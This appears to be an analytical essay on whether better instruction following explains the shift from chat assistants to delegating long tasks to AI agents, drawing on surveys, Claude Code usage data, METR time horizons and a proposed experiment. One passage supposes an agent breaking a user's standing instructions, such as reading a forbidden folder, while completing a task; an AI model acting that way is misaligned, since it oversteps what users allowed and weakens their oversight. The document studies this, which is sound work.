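Trust in the AI's ability is close to the manager's $p$, so its importance fits the calculation, but the weak role of risk does not. Neither the harm a failure would do nor the need to hold someone accountable had a statistically significant correlation with delegation after correction for the number of tests. In some cases, enjoyment seemed to matter more than risk. Participants would leave much less to the AI when reading a bedtime story to their child than when scheduling an important business meeting, although they rated the meeting as riskier.

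Those answers are from before ChatGPT, when few people had used a capable assistant. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from every area. They would delegate the whole task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support.

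Trust was again the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust went with 0.47 points more delegation, both on five-point scales. People also delegated more if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points) or expected to save money (0.07 per point), and less if they feared life becoming less fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Having used AI for a task may make people comfortable delegating it, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have used AI for it. Effects on other people's well-being made no detectable difference, much like risk in the older survey.

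The two surveys used different questions, so we can't use them to measure how far attitudes have moved since 2019. Wheeler and colleagues also asked about a system that could do the task "completely", which removes much of the reason to keep control. This may be why communication scored so high, although the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to approve an email before it went out. Some of Wheeler and colleagues' participants asked for similar control in their open answers, including one who wanted the AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide, though people may have taken that right for granted.

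Neither survey asked how easily people could tell whether the AI had done the task correctly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats ease of checking as a basic attribute of a task, because work that is hard to verify requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. By the manager's calculation, ease of checking could matter as much as trust in the AI's ability. She might reasonably delegate a dull reconciliation of two accounts, where the totals either match or don't, before a summary she would have to check against the whole report.

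## Whether better instruction following explains the move from chat to agents

A finance manager can now hand an agent a job she would once have done through a chat window. One explanation is that models became better at following instructions, users noticed and came to trust them more, and so users handed over longer tasks. Each step seems plausible, but the explanation requires all of them, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

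### Better models, and whether users notice

Models seem to be getting better at following instructions. The best IFBench scores rose from under 50 per cent in 2025 to about 83 per cent in 2026, although Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability improved only slowly.

It is less clear that this skill is what makes a good agent. GPT-5.5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench, but Opus came out slightly ahead on the coding rules of *Harness-IF*. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and even a strong correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, because more capable models tend to do better on every test. If general ability correlated at 0.8 with each of two tests, the tests would correlate at 0.64 with each other ($0.8 \times 0.8$) even if the two skills had no direct connection.

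Developers' statements about training don't show whether better instruction following explains the move to agents either. OpenAI was already training models to follow instructions in 2022, when they could only return text, so the aim is older than today's agents. And if Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis is right that work on coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following, much of the training that made agents useful wasn't training in instruction following.

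Users may not notice a real improvement. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and its user catches 39 per cent of failures, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did with hidden defects. She would see about four failures in 100 tasks before the change and two after it, a difference she could easily attribute to chance.

Some indirect signs suggest that users notice better instruction following. Mittal and colleagues found that the share of reported agent failures that concern adherence to instructions has fallen. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, the share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1 to 8.6 per cent in the eight months to August 2025, while the share about fixing code fell from 16.1 to 13.3 per cent. Anthropic suggests that models had become reliable enough for users to spend less time fixing code. But these are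 also only trends, and the shift on Claude.ai would look the same if people had just discovered that they could build a website with Claude.

### Use rises while trust falls

Among software developers, trust fell in a year when use rose. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its 2025 edition analysed 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag (2026), and 47.1 per cent of respondents said they used AI tools daily. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) give the changes from the year before:

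| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

Sceptical newcomers can't explain much of the fall in trust. Suppose that only people who used AI tools, or planned to use them, answered the question about trust, and that none of the newcomers trusted the output. Trust would then have fallen only to 39 per cent ($43 \times 76/84$). Either some existing users lost trust or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. The second is possible because the respondents aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out.

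The survey shows a trend but doesn't directly test the chain. It asked about accuracy, and a developer can doubt an agent's code while expecting it to stay in the right folder. It also measured use, which includes asking a chat assistant for three lines of code. The 2026 edition won't be fully comparable with earlier ones because it asked instead whether people used "AI tools or AI agents" at work.

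A separate survey from March 2026 suggests that people who use AI more often still tend to trust it more. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47 per cent of weekly users and 38 per cent of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, making it the top barrier in both groups. This correlation could mean that trust leads to use, that use builds trust, or that people who distrust AI have jobs it doesn't suit.

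People can sensibly use a system more while trusting it less. In the board summary calculation, delegating saved the manager a little time even when the agent always failed, as long as she caught nine failures in ten. A developer who runs tests on everything is in a similar position.

### From trust to delegation

Experiments support the last link. For example, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the link between belief and delegation is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign beliefs.

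The effect in that experiment was small, which gives a rough idea of how much the chain could increase delegation. Suppose an upgrade raises an agent's success rate from 80 to 95 per cent. A manager holds her old estimate of 80 per cent as firmly as if it came from ten tasks, and, like the participants, she reacts to each new result about half as strongly as Bayes' rule recommends. After 20 more tasks, her estimate will have risen to about 86 per cent. If she was equally likely to delegate the next task or do it herself, an effect as large as the experiment's would raise her chance of delegating from 50 to 53 per cent.

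Participants only decided who should answer a question, so delegating to a real agent may be different. The manager may also have a threshold, such as never using an agent she thinks is wrong more than one time in seven, so a small rise in trust could change her behaviour suddenly. Still, in this example, an improvement that most developers would be proud of barely changes delegation.

Anthropic (2026) found the same link on a much larger scale by matching about 9,700 Claude users' survey answers to their usage. Those who handed over more whole tasks also thought AI could do more of their work without help. The survey doesn't establish which leads to the other. As Anthropic says, handing over tasks may teach people what AI can do, or people who already think AI is capable may be the most willing to hand tasks over. The survey left out people who rarely used Claude.

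### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what people let agents do. It covers Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

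Experienced users also interrupted more, breaking off about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent at around ten sessions. A turn here is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic reads this increase as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems right, though partly for a mechanical reason, because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer object by rejecting one and have to interrupt instead.

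The longest turns also grew. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The typical turn stayed around 45 seconds.

This growth in the length of runs was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Runs got longer even between releases, when users had the same models. If only model quality mattered, run length would have jumped at each release and stayed level until the next. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust, trying more ambitious tasks, and benefiting from improvements to the product itself.

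But smooth growth doesn't rule out the chain, because users' trust adjusts slowly. Suppose users close 3 per cent of the remaining gap between their trust and a new model's true reliability each day. Half the adjustment then takes 23 days, and a few releases in a row would produce a fairly smooth curve. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which turns any sudden jump into a week-long slope. So the result is consistent both with trust slowly catching up with better models and with users growing more confident in models that hadn't changed.

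Longer runs aren't always a sign of trust, either. The most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data was about agents that kept running without making progress, which produces very long turns. In Claude Code, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A turn also ends when Claude asks a question, so a model that asked fewer questions would run for longer even if its users' trust hadn't changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic thinks the new users and the end of holiday hobby projects may explain this, and people are unlikely to have lost trust so quickly.

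The comparison by experience is also limited because the users who reached 750 sessions were exceptionally heavy users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so they had averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included. Their behavior is weak evidence of how a manager who opens her agent once a week would use it.

The rise could also occur without anyone becoming more trusting, if dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the share who use it rises from 20 to 40 per cent. For departures to explain the whole rise, users who approve automatically would have to be 2.7 times as likely to stay as the others. That seems a lot, but departures could easily explain part of the rise.

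Data from Anthropic's own staff come closest to the pattern that the chain predicts. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and a model that had improved at programming but not at following instructions would also succeed more often and need less help.

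### Whole tasks in chat

Another figure often cited as evidence that people delegate more is the share of "directive" conversations in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A conversation counts as directive when the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Mittal and colleagues attribute the rise in this share to Claude Code, but the figure in Anthropic's report is for Claude.ai, the chat assistant.

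| Conversations from | Share that hand over a whole task |
|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% |
| August 2025 | 39% |
| November 2025 | 32% |

The figure doesn't measure a move to agents, because a conversation can be directive even when the task is short and leaves Claude little to decide, as when someone types "translate this document" and takes the result.

Anthropic considered several reasons for the rise to 39 per cent: models may have become better at getting things right the first time, users may have learned to delegate, or the mix of users may have changed. Part of the rise came from a change in how the conversations were classified. A newer model labelled 49 per cent of the August conversations as automated, a broader category that also includes tasks where the user only gives feedback. The model used for the previous report labelled 45 per cent of them that way. The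 January figure was 41 per cent, so the change of classifier may account for about half of the rise in the broader category.

The share then fell back. Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, led people to work on tasks together with Claude. By February 2026, collaborative conversations had risen again, from 52 to 53 per cent of the total, according to PPC Land. Models probably did not become worse at following instructions between August and November, so something else must be able to move this figure by seven points in three months.

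The move to agents is itself one possible explanation for the fall in the share of chat conversations that hand over a whole task. If 39 of 100 chat conversations hand over a whole task and ten of those tasks go to Claude Code instead, chat is left with 29 out of 90, or 32 per cent, even though nobody is delegating less. The data fit this explanation only partly. Programming is the work most likely to move, but its share of Claude.ai conversations fell only from 36 to 34 per cent, which is what would happen if about three of every 100 conversations, all of them programming, had left. Even if all three had handed over whole tasks, the whole-task share would have fallen only from 39 to 37 per cent.

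Experienced users also behave differently in chat than in Claude Code. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the experienced group handed over whole tasks less often in chat and worked through more drafts with Claude. In Claude Code, more experienced users supervised Claude less. If experience only made people trust Claude more and delegate more, we should see that in both products. Perhaps experienced users send the tasks they want done to an agent and keep chat for work they want to shape. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country, but this comparison also leaves out people who had given up on Claude.

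### Longer tasks, done half the time

Models can now also do much longer tasks, which is a reason to delegate whether or not they follow instructions better. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

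Few people would hand over a task that has an even chance of failing. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ with a time horizon of $h$ is

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

With a horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Chance of success the user wants | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
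| 99% | 24 minutes |

The formula is only a rough guide, since real failures don't occur at a steady rate. Measured horizons are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 2.3 times the central estimate, and it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

An agent can also complete a task while breaking its constraints, for example by reading a forbidden folder. Suppose an agent keeps the manager's standing instructions in 99 per cent of hours of work. It would keep them throughout a 27-hour task only 76 per cent of the time ($0.99^{27}$). If it finishes half of such tasks, and violations are independent of success, it both finishes the task and breaks no rule in 38 per cent of cases. A longer horizon can make this worse in practice, because users are tempted to hand over longer tasks, which give the agent more hours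 in which to break a rule.

The gains are also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). And work inside companies seems harder than tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time with data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

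Anthropic concluded in its autonomy study that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task horizon of nearly five hours, but only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic warns, the first figure is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If there is a gap, ability isn't the only limit on delegation, and trust, tools and habits could also matter.

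### Tools, price, defaults and employers

The rival explanation with the best evidence is that how much people delegate depends on the product they use. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic had a model rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. Among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points, which can't be explained by people using stronger models in Claude Code or by those models following instructions better.

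Requests for blog posts, for example, were similar in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session contained one human message. This is a correlation, because people choose which product to use, and those who want to write one message and leave will choose Claude Code. But a new tool can also create a use that hardly existed before. After Anthropic gave its chat assistant web search in early 2025, the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 per cent.

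Price seems to matter less. Among companies that build on Claude, the most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones, and Anthropic found only weak sensitivity to price. But Anthropic compared different tasks at one time, so the finding can't show what would happen to delegation if the price of every task halved. Cheaper models may also matter more to small businesses than to the companies that adopted Claude early.

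A change in default settings can change how people use agents even if their trust stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts with an automatic check in new Claude Code sessions, so a session without approvals is now weak evidence that the user trusts the agent. Even before that, in June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Some users of that mode presumably trusted the agent, and others were tired of clicking through prompts. The coding tool Cursor has a similar automatic check, and only about 7 per cent of chats in that mode are interrupted at all.

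Employers can decide whether their staff use agents. Garner Health, an American health company, made the automatic mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes both automation that management introduced and experiments that employees started. Its interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. An employee whose job has been reorganised around an agent will delegate to it regardless of her opinion of it.

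People may also supervise agents less because they lack the time, and this kind of reliance may involve very little trust. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Among companies that build on Claude, the autonomy study found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. One of its explanations is that nobody can approve every step of a long task.

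This evidence comes largely from programmers and one company's customers. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic saw from companies building on its models, and code is unusually easy to test. The finance manager can't run a program to check whether her summary is cautious enough, so she may never move from chat to agents as developers did.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

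A developer of agents could test most of these explanations on new users with two versions of one model that complete equally many tasks but differ in how often they follow constraints. Extra training on constraints could produce the version that follows them more often. The developer would have to check that this training hadn't made the model worse at other tasks, since Pyatkin and colleagues found that it can lower the quality of ordinary answers.

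The company would randomly assign each user to one of the two versions and to one of two defaults, either approving every action or relying on an automatic check. After every task, half the users in each group would also receive an independently checked list showing which constraints the agent had kept. The list would help separate the effect of what the agent does from the effect of what users notice, because it changes what users know about the agent's compliance but not the compliance itself.

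For six months, the company would record how long each task users handed over would take a person, which permissions users gave, and how much they said they trusted the agent. It would keep counting users who left.

| If this drives delegation | The experiment should show |
|---|---|
| Better instruction following | Longer tasks with the more compliant version, after trust in it has risen |
| Users noticing it | A bigger difference between the versions among users who get the list |
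| Defaults | Less supervision under the automatic check with either version, and no change in trust |
| Departures | A rise among those who stay that disappears when people who left count as delegating nothing |

Ability, tools and price would be the same for everyone, so they couldn't cause a difference between the groups. To measure their effects, the company would have to vary them too, for example by giving some users a more capable model that follows constraints no better. Pressure from employers is harder to include. The simplest approach would be to recruit people who choose and pay for the agent themselves, then repeat the experiment in companies, assigning whole teams at random.

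A large developer could run the experiment. It would need about 1,100 users with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent in the share of users who hand over long tasks. Showing that the list changes the size of that effect would take about four times as many users, still under 10,000 in total, if the change is as large as the effect itself.

The less compliant version would break more rules in real people's work, so the company should limit both versions to actions that users can undo. This would exclude sending an email, the kind of action the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study most wanted to approve.
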